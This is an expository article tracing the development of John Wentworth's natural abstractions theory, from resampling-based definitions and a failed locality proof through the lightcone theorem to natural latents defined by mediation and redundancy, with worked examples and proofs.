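Wentworth's formula treats all lengths as equally likely beforehand. With the assumed spread of 10 mm, the last drift would be about 11 mm. After 5,000 rounds (50 million individual redraws), the final state is about as informative as one direct measurement of the original stick.

The length is much easier to lose than the result of the coin flip, because it can drift by hundredths of a millimetre at a time, while the result is lost only if a majority of slips flip at once. Losing the length takes time only proportional to N.

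How much redundant information the stick has depends on which limit you take. With 10,000 measurements and infinitely many rounds, it has none. If you fix the number of rounds and let the number of measurements go to infinity, the drift shrinks to zero and the length survives exactly. If both grow together, with half as many rounds as measurements, the drift stays at σ however large the system gets. The definition doesn't specify which limit to use. Wentworth acknowledged this; he was aiming for a physicist's level of rigor and left the limits for a mathematician to work out. For practical purposes, he counts information as abstract if it takes a very long time to lose, so the length qualifies when N is large.

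A commenter pointed out that if the system is infinite from the outset, the initial and final states will often share an infinite amount of information, and took this as a reason not to expect a small summary. Whether that follows depends on what "small" means. The stick's exact length takes infinitely many bits to preserve because it has infinitely many digits, but it is a single number, so the summary has only one dimension.

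### Independence at a distance

Wentworth's main claim for the new definition was that it reproduces the old one and improves on it. He stated two theorems and sketched a proof of each.

The locality theorem applies to systems where each chunk interacts directly with only a few neighbours, as patches of metal do. If the distribution P factors over a graph, so does the distribution of the final state given the start, P[X(∞) | X(0)]. In the gear, this means once you know the rotation speed, the leftover rattling of each patch still interacts only with the rattling of the patches it touches. Wentworth cared about this because it would let someone add detail to one part of a high-level picture without working out the detail everywhere else.

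The resampling version of the telephone theorem concerns chunks that are far apart. Let F contain everything that resampling conserves. Then for any infinite sequence of nested Markov blankets B₁, B₂, ... that don't overlap,

I(B₁; Bₙ | F(X)) → 0 as n grows

Once you know the conserved quantities, one part of the system gives you no further information about distant parts. The same F is supposed to work for every source and every sequence of blankets.

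The idea behind the proof is that information can travel far only if one can compute it from every layer it passes through. If that is possible, then discarding a chunk in one layer does no damage, because the neighbouring layers still determine the information and the new value has to agree with them. So whatever travels far also survives resampling. In more detail:

1. If the locality theorem is true, the Markov blankets of the original system are also Markov blankets of the final state, once we know the start.
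2. The telephone theorem therefore applies to the final state. Whatever B₁ and Bₙ still share, given the start, either fades to nothing or is in some deterministic constraint fₙ(Bₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Bₙ₊₁).
3. Resampling can't change the value of such a constraint. While you redraw a chunk of Bₙ, the value remains in Bₙ₊₁, and while you redraw a chunk of Bₙ₊₁, it remains in Bₙ.
4. The start therefore already determines the value. Someone who knows the start learns nothing more from it, so the shared information must fade to nothing.

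If resampling conserves only the gear's rotation speed, the gear's motion splits into a global part that every patch reflects and a local part that is independent between distant patches.

### The proof that failed

Step 1 of this argument relies on the locality theorem. Wentworth's proof of that theorem also has four steps:

1. In the long run, redrawing any one chunk leaves the distribution of the final state, given the start, unchanged.
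2. Each redraw depends only on the chunk's neighbours, because in the original distribution the neighbours make the chunk independent of everything else.
3. So in the final state too, each chunk is independent of everything else given its neighbours and the start.
4. By the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, a standard result about graphical models, a distribution with this property factors over the graph.

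Wentworth later withdrew this proof. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) checked their long review of his results, *Natural Abstractions*, with him, and it reports that he considers the proof incorrect.

Step 4 has a gap, whether or not it is the error he had in mind. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem assumes that every combination of values has a nonzero probability, but deterministic constraints rule some out. A small example shows that this matters. Suppose six chunks are arranged in a circle. Each is red, green or blue, no two neighbours share a colour, and all 66 permitted colourings are equally likely. This distribution factors over the circle because its only constraints are between neighbours.

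Suppose the chunks start as red, green, red, green, red, green. A redraw can change a chunk only if its two neighbours have the same colour, since otherwise only one colour is available. If chunks 1 and 4 are both red after many redraws, chunks 2 and 3 must be green and blue in some order, and so must chunks 5 and 6. Given the colours of chunks 1 and 4, the two orders are independent in the original distribution, but in the resampled one each determines the other. If chunks 2 and 3 are green then blue, chunks 5 and 6 must be blue then green, because the alternative is red, green, blue, red, green, blue. In that colouring every chunk has two neighbours of different colours, so no redraw can lead into it or out of it.

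Steps 1 to 3 of the proof hold in this example, but the conclusion is false. Resampling never changes the number of times the colours cycle through red, green and blue around the whole circle. Because that number is fixed, opposite sides of the circle are not independent. The locality theorem therefore can't be true as stated for every system with deterministic constraints. The example doesn't settle the weaker claim that chunks become independent as the distance between them grows without limit.

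Wentworth had hoped to build on locality. In *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), he argued that once you know the abstractions, the remaining detail should follow a maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most uncertain distribution with given averages. Physicists describe gases this way, and such distributions are much easier to compute with than most. His argument used his own generalization of an older theorem in statistics. Roughly, if a low-dimensional summary of a sparsely connected system contains all the system's information about some parameters, then nearly all of the system's distribution must have the maximum-entropy form. Wentworth replaced the parameters with the starting state and the data with the final state. This requires F to be low-dimensional and, as in the locality theorem, the final state given the starting state to factor over a sparse graph.

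He mentioned a proof of the maximum-entropy result in a later update. By March 2023 he had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that this proof was also wrong, and that he thought there was an 80% chance that the maximum-entropy result itself was false. Lorell (2025) describes a different mistake, in a later theorem about resampling latents. The same two ideas were the basis for Wentworth's estimate, in February 2022, that one could compute abstractions in time proportional to the cube of the number of variables. He felt then that the hard part was over, but without the locality proof the estimate has little support.

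### What is left of the link

Chan, Lang and Jenner connect the two definitions by a different argument, which doesn't use the locality theorem. Given any infinite sequence of nonoverlapping blankets B₁, B₂, and so on, f∞ is the limit of the telephone theorem's summaries f₁(B₁), f₂(B₂), and so on. Resampling one chunk changes at most one blanket, because the blankets don't overlap. Changing one term of a sequence doesn't change its limit, so f∞ stays the same. Since F contains everything that survives resampling, f∞ must be a function of F.

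If the argument is right, F contains the telephone summary for every possible sequence of blankets. This covers the case of the sealed box of gas, whose energy is part of F because it stays the same from one snapshot in time to the next.

They present this as a sketch and doubt that it is yet a proof. In an appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, they list what is missing. Someone would first have to define X(∞) properly, perhaps as the limit of the forecasts P[X(t) | X(0)] if that limit exists, and then show that F itself survives resampling and that any other function of the chunks that survives is a function of F. The order of the limits also needs to be dealt with. Redrawing even a million chunks leaves infinitely many blankets untouched, but running the process forever eventually reaches all of them.

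Even a complete version of the sketched proof would not establish Wentworth's claim that distant chunks are independent given F. F may contain more than the telephone summary for a given sequence, and extra information can create dependence as well as remove it. For example, two independent coin flips become perfectly dependent for someone who learns only whether they match. Learning the total in the circle of colours has the same effect on the circle's two sides. In 2022, the only argument for Wentworth's claim relied on locality.

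Both arguments are also about perfect conservation over infinite distances. *Maxent and Abstractions* already conceded that, under approximation, it isn't clear that the information resampling preserves is the information that travels far. Wentworth thought both kinds of information were useful. Independence at a distance simplifies planning and inference, and knowing which quantities a Gibbs sampler conserves makes it practical to use on larger systems. He had no efficient way to compute both in a large system and compare them.

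### Is the summary small?

The first claim in Wentworth's wider hypothesis about natural abstractions is that, for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system can hold all the information relevant far away. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, he wrote that if the proofs basically held up and the loopholes weren't critical, this claim was now "basically proven", at least for worlds with local laws like ours. He then listed the remaining work, including the dimension of the summary, which he had not yet addressed.

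Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the claim is interesting only if a small summary suffices, and none of the theorems bears on that. Some summary always suffices, since the full state of the system is one. In their appendix, they point out the same mistake in Wentworth's remarks about the telephone theorem.

Resampling doesn't help with this, as an example from the appendix shows. Suppose you take k independent numbers and write each one twice, so that the system has 2k chunks. If you discard any chunk, you can restore it exactly from its copy. Resampling therefore never changes anything, all the information in the system counts as redundant, and the summary needs k numbers, however large k is. The example is artificial, but real systems have many neighbouring parts that are tightly coupled to each other and to nothing else. Such couplings would fill F with local detail that no one would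 call an abstraction.

The obvious fix is to discard several chunks at a time. Discarding both twins at once loses the number they shared, but the gear's rotation speed survives because thousands of other patches still reflect it. Wentworth accepted this change, but it requires choosing how many chunks to discard together. Discarding two at a time still preserves anything with three copies, and discarding too many in a finite system would lose the rotation speed as well. Chan, Lang and Jenner saw no principled way to choose the number.

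Wentworth conceded the main point, replying that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time" and had made too strong a claim. Chan, Lang and Jenner strongly agreed with him that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but they thought the reasons for believing it came from intuition and from examples like the gear. They also thought that experiments were more likely than theorems to settle what remained uncertain.

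There were few experiments. In a 2022 progress report that the appendix quotes, Wentworth wrote that he and a colleague had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but it "basically did not work". He said a calculation of "local" abstractions in a neural network that generates images had gone quite well. He hadn't written up either.

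Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested a more direct test, which is to train a model on images of handwritten digits, take one image, and redraw it pixel by pixel for a long time. If redundancy picks out the abstractions people use, a six should remain a six, perhaps in the same style of handwriting, while the accidental details of the strokes change. They noted several problems with this test, including that a trained model only approximates the true distribution of digits and gives high probability to some images that don't look like digits. Whatever survived might therefore be redundant in the model but not in handwriting.

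## Two attempts to avoid infinite limits: minimal latents and the lightcone theorem

Chan, Lang and Jenner objected to theorems about infinite distances because most of the abstractions people care about matter at finite distances and then fade. Their example was a gear's rotation speed, which is useful to someone standing a few feet away, is noise in another galaxy, and will have left no trace by the heat death of the universe. They thought that a finite theory would also raise new questions, such as whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or shade into one another.

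Wentworth agreed, and said he had been working on the finite case for a couple of months. He said his proofs were loose partly because he saw little point in making them rigorous before he knew how to handle finite approximations. He also conceded that the finite case was harder than he had expected, and that simply adding error terms to the old arguments gave weak results.

*Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* reports a short finite argument from a conversation with Wentworth. Suppose 1,000 chunks together hold 10 bits of information about a target variable, and we remove them one at a time, always choosing the chunk whose removal loses the most information about the target. The losses add up to 10 bits, so at some step even the worst removal loses no more than 0.01 bits. At that point we can leave out any one of the remaining chunks and lose almost nothing, so whatever they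 still reveal about the target is redundant. The hope was that interesting abstractions would turn up at these plateaus, where removals lose almost nothing. But a plateau can also occur because no information is left. If the target is the jitter of one atom, the first removal may lose everything, and the other 999 steps are then a plateau at zero.

### Minimal latents

The definition Wentworth proposed in December 2022 mentions neither distance nor limits. He started from how children learn words. A toddler can recognise apples by sight after seeing perhaps one to three examples, far too few to single out the right category from all the possible ways of sorting images. Wentworth concluded that the child must already have something like the category before hearing the word. Since people mostly understand each other, they must have arrived at roughly the same categories.

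So he imagined a learner who knows the joint distribution of the chunks and is free to choose the latents. If the chunks are individual trees, a sensible latent is the general facts about trees, because these explain why one tree helps to predict another. "Every fact about every tree" would also make the trees independent, but it summarises nothing. The minimal latent Λ\* is at the other extreme. It must make the chunks independent,

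P[X₁, ..., Xₙ | Λ\*] = P[X₁ | Λ\*] · ... · P[Xₙ | Λ\*]

and for every other latent Λ that does so, there must be a Markov chain

Λ\* → Λ → (X₁, ..., Xₙ)

Someone who knows Λ can learn nothing more about the chunks from Λ\*. Wentworth also excludes irrelevant additions to Λ\*, such as the result of a coin flip.

The second condition is stricter than having the fewest bits. Using the first flip from the bag of coins as a latent makes the two flips independent, because once you know it there is nothing left to predict about it. The second flip does the same. Each is only 1 bit, but neither contains the other, so neither is minimal. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* has this problem in a second proposal for handwritten digits, which is to train a program to compress the images as far as possible while keeping the pixels independent given the compressed version. The program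 would search for the smallest latent, but that latent might contain information that some larger latent lacks.

Redundancy follows from the two conditions:

1. Suppose you know every chunk except Xᵢ. Only one chunk is still uncertain, so there is nothing for it to be correlated with.
2. The other chunks, X₋ᵢ, therefore count as a latent that makes all the chunks independent.
3. By minimality, X₋ᵢ must contain everything that Λ\* reveals about the chunks. It follows that P[Λ\* | X] = P[Λ\* | X₋ᵢ].
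4. The same reasoning works for every i, so you can learn Λ\* equally well whichever chunk is missing.

This means that redrawing a single chunk can't change what the system reveals about Λ\*, and so Λ\* can contain only information that survives resampling. None of these steps uses the locality theorem, so they are unaffected by the failure of its proof. (In the later definition of natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell assume redundancy directly.)

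### When there is no minimal latent

All of this describes what a minimal latent must be like if one exists, but none exists for the two coin flips. Step 4 requires that each flip alone gives the same forecast of Λ\* as both together. Heads–heads and heads–tails must therefore give the same forecast, because the first flip is the same, and so must heads–tails and tails–tails, because the second flip is the same. Tails–heads must match heads–heads for the same reason. All four outcomes then give the same forecast, so Λ\* has no information about the flips and can't account for the 0.32 bits that they share.

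A thousand flips don't solve the problem, because you can turn any sequence of flips into any other by changing one flip at a time, and no single change is allowed to alter the forecast. Wentworth and Lorell later stated the general rule that, if every combination of values is possible, an exact natural latent exists only if the chunks were already independent. The rule also covers minimal latents, which they showed are always natural.

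The same fact was why no information survived resampling in finite systems, and it still applied once the definition no longer used an infinite limit. With a thousand flips, the coin's bias nearly meets both conditions, but using it requires a theory of variables that meet them only approximately. In 2022 Wentworth expected approximate versions of his arguments to work, but said he had no proofs or even proof sketches.

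Besides noise, leftover correlations between chunks are an obstacle. Neighbouring patches of a gear push on each other, so they remain correlated even when you know the rotation speed. Similarly, two trees of the same species have more in common than the general facts about trees. Wentworth recognised that a minimal latent exists only when the chunks are independent given the redundant information, and that this condition is often too strong.

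He therefore weakened the requirement. In a system with infinitely many chunks, any finite set of them now had to be nearly independent of all but a finite number of the others, sharing less than some small ε of information with them. Each patch can then stay correlated with its neighbours. The weaker requirement also means that you must be able to recover the latent after dropping any finite set of chunks, which excludes anything that only two trees share.

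One reader noticed that the choice of ε affects which abstraction you get. A large ε might allow a single latent for all trees. With a smaller ε, you might have to divide the trees into species, give each species its own latent, and then group the species, which would produce a hierarchy much like a biologist's. The definition has no rule for choosing ε.

The weaker requirement also reintroduces an infinite limit, because a real gear has finitely many patches, and "all but a finite number" of them could be none. Wentworth's argument that a suitable latent exists relied on his earlier claim that distant chunks are independent given whatever resampling conserves, and the proof of that claim later failed. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* lists proving that minimal latents exist in a fairly large and realistic setting as an open task, so that the theory isn't "empty".

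Wentworth counted the agreement between information at a distance, redundancy and minimal latents among his main mathematical evidence that he was on the right track. The argument from minimality to redundancy supports this agreement, but he had much less evidence for the link between redundancy and distance.

### The lightcone theorem

In May 2023 Wentworth published a result that is exact at finite distances and needs only a finite number of steps. It again uses resampling, but each step now redraws a set of chunks, no two of which are neighbours in the graph. Every state still has the system's distribution P, so we can treat the system we observe as X(T), the output of T resampling steps, and the initial state X(0) as a latent. The theorem is that any sets of chunks in X(T) that are at least 2T links apart are exactly independent given X(0).

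This surprised Wentworth. A year earlier, he would have guessed that something like it held approximately for large T, but not exactly for finite T.

To see why it is true, suppose we have a long row of numbered chunks, each interacting only with its neighbours, and let T = 3. We redraw the even-numbered chunks in step 1, the odd ones in step 2 and the even ones again in step 3. Each redraw depends on the current values of the two neighbours and on a new random number. We can trace any final value back to the random numbers and starting values that could have affected it.

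| | Chunk 10 | Chunk 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls in step 3 | 10 | 16 |
| Rolls in step 2 | 9, 11 | 15, 17 |
| Rolls in step 1 | 8, 10, 12 | 14, 16, 18 |
| Starting values | 7, 9, 11, 13 | 13, 15, 17, 19 |

Chunks 10 and 16 are six links apart and share no rolls. Both depend on the starting value of chunk 13, but X(0) includes that value. Since the rolls are independent of one another, the two chunks are independent given X(0). Chunks 10 and 14 are only four links apart, and both depend on the roll for chunk 12 in step 1, so they can still be correlated given X(0).

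In general, influence spreads at most one link per step, so a single roll can't reach two places 2T links apart. This is also true for whole regions, and for any number of regions at once. The name "lightcone" comes from physics, where nothing travels faster than light, so the region an event can affect widens over time like a cone.

Wentworth's own proof is longer. He imagines a version of the process that never redraws the ring of chunks T links away from some region. Given X(0), that ring is fixed and separates the inside from the outside, so the two are independent. The change to the process spreads only one link per step, so by step T it hasn't affected the region or anything 2T links away from it. Those parts are therefore independent in the original process too. When a commenter suggested simply tracing the spread of influence, Wentworth said it would probably work.

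Unlike the locality theorem, this result doesn't need the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, so it holds even with deterministic constraints. In the circle of six colours, for example, chunks two links apart are independent after one step, given the starting state. After two steps, the result would apply only to chunks four links apart, and the circle has none. Opposite sides of the circle become dependent only later.

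The theorem stops applying in this way in every finite system once T is large enough. If every chunk interacts directly with every other, it never applies. This is true of the ten slips of paper after someone has taken the coin away. Each slip is one link from all the others, so no two are far enough apart even for T = 1, although the slips are about as redundant as a noisy record can be.

### What the readers asked

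One commenter thought the theorem was obvious, because if nothing except X(0) could have affected both regions, they are independent given X(0). Wentworth agreed that it was obvious once you saw it, but said it was much less obvious when he didn't know what to look for.

The same commenter asked why the start must have distribution P, since the proof doesn't seem to use this. Wentworth replied that the independence holds for any start. But from a different start, X(T) would generally not have the distribution of the original system, so X(0) couldn't serve as a latent for it.

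The commenter also couldn't see what the theorem had to do with abstraction. Abstractions are interesting because they let people ignore much of the information that might have mattered, while the theorem only lets them ignore information that could never have mattered. X(0) is also a complete state of the system, with as many variables as the system itself, so replacing the system with X(0) doesn't simplify anything.

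Wentworth replied that noise from the resampling between X(0) and X(T) wipes out a lot of information that could have mattered, and that an abstraction should leave this information out. The commenter then asked why he needed the lightcone theorem, since resampling discards that information with or without it.

His answer compared X(0) to the bias of a die. Someone who has only the joint distribution of many rolls would like to discover the bias, so that they can think about each roll separately. The lightcone theorem offers something similar for distant regions. One can write the distribution of the system as

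P[X(T)] = Σ P[X(T) | X(0)] · P[X(0)]

where the sum runs over all possible starts, and given any one start, distant regions are independent. This is a useful way to think about the system only if a small summary can stand in for X(0), as a few numbers do for the die. The commenter understood the comparison but still saw the theorem as a nice example on which to try out techniques, and couldn't see why it was a foundation for natural abstraction.

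Another reader worried that different choices of regions might lead to different abstractions, since one can draw the regions anywhere. Wentworth hoped that all choices would give approximately the same summary if T was large enough.

When the number of steps T is small, much of the detail in X(0) still affects the outcome. A larger T removes more of that detail, but independence then begins farther away. T therefore acts as a distance scale, which a finite theory should have, but the theorem doesn't determine its value.

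### The missing summary

Wentworth's candidate for the summary was the whole forecast of the final state:

Λ = the list of ln P[X(T) = x | X(0)] for every possible x

This contains exactly the information in X(0) that is relevant to X(T). But like the 2020 definition, it treats information as either relevant or not, so it keeps every trace of X(0) that remains in X(T), however faint. At finite T, someone has to decide which traces are small enough to ignore.

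An *eigendecomposition* is one natural way to do this. It splits the table of probabilities for moving from one state to another into patterns, each of which shrinks by a fixed factor with every round of resampling. A pattern that loses a fifth of its strength each round is 99% gone after 20 rounds, while one that loses a thousandth keeps 98%. Dropping the patterns that fade quickly would leave a short summary. But small errors in probabilities can be large errors in bits. If a forecast based on the summary gives a chance of one in a million to something that happens one time in a thousand, the penalty is about 10 bits whenever it happens. If the forecast gives it no chance at all, the penalty is infinite. Decomposing the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this problem, but the results no longer combine neatly from one round to the next. Wentworth was still looking for theorems to justify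 that approach.

Even a good approximate summary might be a huge table, so Wentworth needed an efficient way to represent it. His idea was to choose large regions, at least 2T links apart, that together contain most of the system. Given Λ, the log-probability of all these regions is the sum of their separate log-probabilities. On a row of chunks with T = 3, regions of 1,000 chunks need gaps of only five, so they cover 99.5% of the row. One would then treat them as covering all of it, a step Wentworth called "extremely sketchy". Although the gaps are small, everything that passes between the regions has to go through them.

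If the step is allowed, the statistical theorem he had used in 2022 to argue for maximum-entropy distributions might apply again. Λ would then be equivalent to a sum of one term from each region, plus a limited number of exceptions, much as the total energy of a gas is close to the sum of the energies of its parts. The theorem applies only if Λ has at most about half as many dimensions as the system has variables. It would give such a small summary a convenient form, but it assumes that the summary exists.

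The 2025 update to *The Plan* lists the telephone theorem and natural latents among the main results so far, but not the lightcone theorem. It also describes a related problem with boundaries as unsolved. Someone with all the long-range information about a system still doesn't know how to fill in the detail of one small neighbourhood, because they would first have to draw a realistic boundary for it.

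By the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell had moved to a definition that doesn't involve a sampler. When they presented the mathematics of natural latents that December, they singled out its handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing.

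## The third definition: mediation plus redundancy

In a sealed box of gas at equilibrium, you could work out the temperature and pressure by tracking every molecule in one tiny chunk. You could do the same with another tiny chunk far away, and the two answers would almost agree. Even a cube of air a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 25 million molecules, enough to fix the temperature to within about 0.05°C. Once you know the temperature and pressure, the molecules in one chunk give you almost no further help in predicting those in the other.

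Under the definition from late 2023, a latent is a *natural latent* if it satisfies two conditions, exactly or within a stated error. It satisfies *mediation* if the chunks are independent once you know the latent, and *redundancy* if you can learn the latent from different parts of the system. For the two chunks of gas, the pair (temperature, pressure) is a natural latent. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell use a container of fixed size, where the temperature alone is enough because it determines the pressure.

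Mediation is the same equation that minimal latents had to satisfy:

P[X₁, ..., Xₙ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · ... · P[Xₙ | Λ]

For two chunks, the error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information they still share once you know Λ. In the gas this is tiny but not zero. If the box was once hot at one end and cold at the other, the exact laws of motion preserve traces of that difference in delicate correlations between distant molecules, although no realistic observer could use them.

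The shared colour of two playing cards can satisfy both conditions exactly. Someone flips a fair coin to choose red or black, then draws one card of that colour at random from each of two packs. You can read the colour off either card, and once you know it, neither card helps you guess the other. The colour is therefore a natural latent.

| Latent | What the cards still share, given the latent | Uncertainty about the latent, given the first card | Uncertainty about the latent, given the second card |
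|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| The colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The suit of the first card | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| The first card itself | 0 | 0 | 4.7 bits |

A constant is perfectly redundant but explains nothing, while a copy of one card explains everything but includes detail that the other card lacks. No latent computed from these cards can be less redundant than the copy. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* proves that for any latent computed from two chunks X and Y, the uncertainty about the latent is at most H(Y|X) given X and at most H(X|Y) given Y. Both bounds are 4.7 bits for these cards.

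You can compute the value of an exact natural latent for two chunks from either chunk, so there must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1. This is a deterministic constraint, as in the telephone theorem, but it holds between two chunks rather than along an endless chain of blankets. The chunks must also be independent given the latent's value. Conversely, Wentworth and Lorell point out that any deterministic constraint between the chunks is a natural latent if the chunks are independent given its value.

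### Weak and strong redundancy

The 2023 version of redundancy was the mild one that minimal latents also satisfy, where you can leave out any one chunk:

P[Λ | X] = P[Λ | X₋ᵢ] for every i

Under *weak redundancy*, leaving out any one chunk Xᵢ loses almost no information about Λ. The error is I(Λ;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ), the information about Λ that the missing chunk would add. The unknown bias of a die rolled 1,000 times satisfies this condition very well, because any 999 rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000. It also satisfies mediation, because the rolls are independent given the bias.

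Weak redundancy leads to error bounds that grow with the number of chunks. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* therefore switches to *strong redundancy*, where any single chunk gives as much information about the latent as all of them together:

P[Λ | X] = P[Λ | Xᵢ] for every i

The example there is a bucket of water at equilibrium, in which a thermometer gives the same reading wherever you put it.

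If each roll is a chunk, the die fails this condition badly, because you can hardly tell from a single six whether it favours sixes. The die does much better if each chunk is a large batch, such as the two batches of 1,000 rolls in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024). If the die is roughly fair, either batch gives the chance of a six to within about 1.2 percentage points. The latent is the same, but the rolls are divided differently. Larger chunks also work for kinds of animal. You can't learn how many legs dogs usually have from one dog, which may have three, but you can from any random batch of a thousand.

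*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* compares weak and strong redundancy in a system of 24 independent measurements of one normally distributed quantity. The unit in this table is the quantity's standard deviation, and the random error in each measurement is half as large.

| Measurements you see | Typical error of your estimate | Information you lack, compared with all 24 |
|---|---|---|
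| 1 | 0.45 | 2.14 bits |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.49 bits |
| 23 | 0.104 | 0.03 bits |
| 24 | 0.102 | 0 |

With 24 separate chunks, the strong redundancy error is 2.14 bits and the weak redundancy error is 0.03 bits. Grouping the measurements into two batches of 12 reduces the strong error to about half a bit.

That last half bit remains however large the batches are, because doubling the data always shrinks the typical error by a factor of about 1.4, which amounts to about half a bit of information about a single unknown number. But the batches' estimates get closer together as the batches grow, so they eventually match to almost any precision you fixed in advance. This is why *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes learning the bias "to reasonable precision".

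In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell adopted a simpler and stricter condition:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Each chunk on its own must now determine the latent, with at most ε bits of uncertainty left. They call a variable that meets this condition a *redund*. Their example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, to the extent that you can work it out from any small patch of the picture.

A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave an everyday example of how this differs from strong redundancy. Suppose your mirror fogs up and you get goose pimples exactly when the temperature is on one side of a certain threshold. Once you have checked either the mirror or your skin, the other gives you no more information about the temperature. The temperature therefore satisfies strong redundancy, even though you still don't know its value. Only whether it is above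 or below the threshold is a redund.

In this example, a latent that meets the older conditions comes with a coarser one that meets the new condition. For two chunks, this holds in general, up to a constant factor in the total error. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, from August 2026, gave a computer-checked proof with a factor of 1,771, which contributors have since lowered to 96.

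### A mediator determines every redund

The central theorem is that if one latent Λ is a mediator, meaning that the chunks are independent given Λ, and another latent Λ′ is a redund, then Λ determines Λ′. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Λ to a pipe between two chunks. All the information they share must pass through the pipe, so anything you can find at both ends must also be in the pipe.

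The version with errors starts from three inequalities:

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ δ, H(Λ′|X₁) ≤ ε₁, H(Λ′|X₂) ≤ ε₂

Given Λ, the chunks share at most δ bits. The first chunk leaves at most ε₁ bits of uncertainty about Λ′, and the second at most ε₂. The theorem is that

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ δ + ε₁ + ε₂

so someone who knows Λ is uncertain about Λ′ by no more than the sum of the three errors. A short proof uses only basic facts about entropy.

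1. H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁). For someone who knows Λ, the uncertainty about Λ′ consists of a part that seeing X₁ would remove and a part that would remain.
2. H(Λ′|Λ,X₁) ≤ H(Λ′|X₁) ≤ ε₁. The part that would remain is at most ε₁, because knowing Λ as well as X₁ can't increase the average uncertainty about Λ′.
3. I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ). The pair Λ′ and X₂ has at least as much information about X₁ as Λ′ has alone.
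4. I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ) = I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂). What the pair reveals about X₁ is what X₂ reveals, plus whatever Λ′ adds for someone who has already seen X₂.
5. I(X₂;X₁|Λ) ≤ δ. This is the mediation error.
6. I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂) ≤ H(Λ′|Λ,X₂) ≤ H(Λ′|X₂) ≤ ε₂. Two variables can't share more information than the uncertainty about one of them, and someone who has seen X₂ has at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ′.
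7. Steps 3 to 6 limit the part that X₁ would remove to δ + ε₂. Adding the ε₁ from step 2 gives the result.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* derives the same bound with graphs. The starting graph has arrows from Λ to the chunks X₁ and X₂. Adding a copy of Λ′ as a child of each chunk adds ε₁ and ε₂ to the error. Removing the chunks then leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, whose error is H(Λ′|Λ).

The proof makes no assumption about how Λ and Λ′ are related, and it needs only two chunks. In a system of a thousand chunks, it is enough to find two for which the errors are small.

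In the card example, the theorem means that every mediator reveals the colour. The suit of the first card is a mediator, and it determines the colour. But a mediator doesn't have to reveal details that only one card has. For example, the colour makes the cards independent without revealing the rank of either.

The 2023 conditions supported only the weaker conclusion that Λ′ adds no information about the chunks once you know Λ. Even this needed an extra assumption, because those conditions allow latents to contain noise. For example, let Λ be the colour of the cards together with the result of an unrelated coin flip, and let Λ′ be "yes" if the coin landed heads or the first card is a picture card, but not both. Seeing one or both cards tells you nothing about Λ′, so Λ′ counts as perfectly redundant under the 2023 conditions. But Λ includes the coin flip, so someone who knows both Λ and Λ′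 can work out whether the first card is a picture card, which Λ alone doesn't reveal. The 2025 condition excludes this case because each card leaves a full bit of uncertainty about Λ′.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so we can apply the theorem to it in two ways.

Because a natural latent is a redund, it is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator determines it. The complete history of all the molecules between the two chunks of gas would also make the chunks independent, but anyone who knew that history could work out the temperature and pressure.

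A natural latent is the largest redund because, as a mediator, it determines every other redund. For example, either chunk of gas is enough to determine whether the temperature is above 50°C, and so is the pair (temperature, pressure).

Any mediator therefore contains at least as much information as any redund, and a natural latent exists only when a single latent is both. The December 2022 definition required minimality, and checking that directly would mean comparing a latent with every other mediator. Under the third definition, you can check a single latent for mediation and redundancy, and its minimality follows.

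Two natural latents over the same chunks must determine each other. They can differ only in how they express the information, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do. For a gas, the pair (temperature, density) carries the same information as (temperature, pressure), because the gas law converts one into the other. If both latents have a mediation error of at most δ and redundancy errors of at most ε, each leaves at most δ + 2ε bits of uncertainty about the other.

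### Translation between two agents

Suppose Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λᴬ in Alice's model and given Λᴮ in Bob's. In March 2025 Wentworth and Lorell were asking when one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's. By September they had made the question more precise, asking when Alice can be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever mediator Bob uses.

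Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers if hers is natural, since every mediator determines a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other mediator gives her this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each chunk alone is a mediator, as with the two coin flips. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which makes it a redund.

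In the card example, suppose Alice's latent is the suit of the first card and Bob's is the second card. If Bob's card is red, he knows that the first card is red too, but he can't tell whether it is a heart or a diamond, so Alice's latent doesn't translate into his. If she had used the colour, it would have translated into any mediator he chose. The result requires Alice's latent to be a mediator, since otherwise she could use the constant 7, which translates into anything but carries no information about the cards.

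This helps with the earlier case of Alice's biased die and Bob's neural net. Suppose Bob's net reads the first batch of rolls and then predicts the second batch from its internal state alone. If its predictions match Alice's, the batches are independent given that state. The state must therefore contain the bias of the die, to the precision that both batches support, even if no single number in the net corresponds to it.

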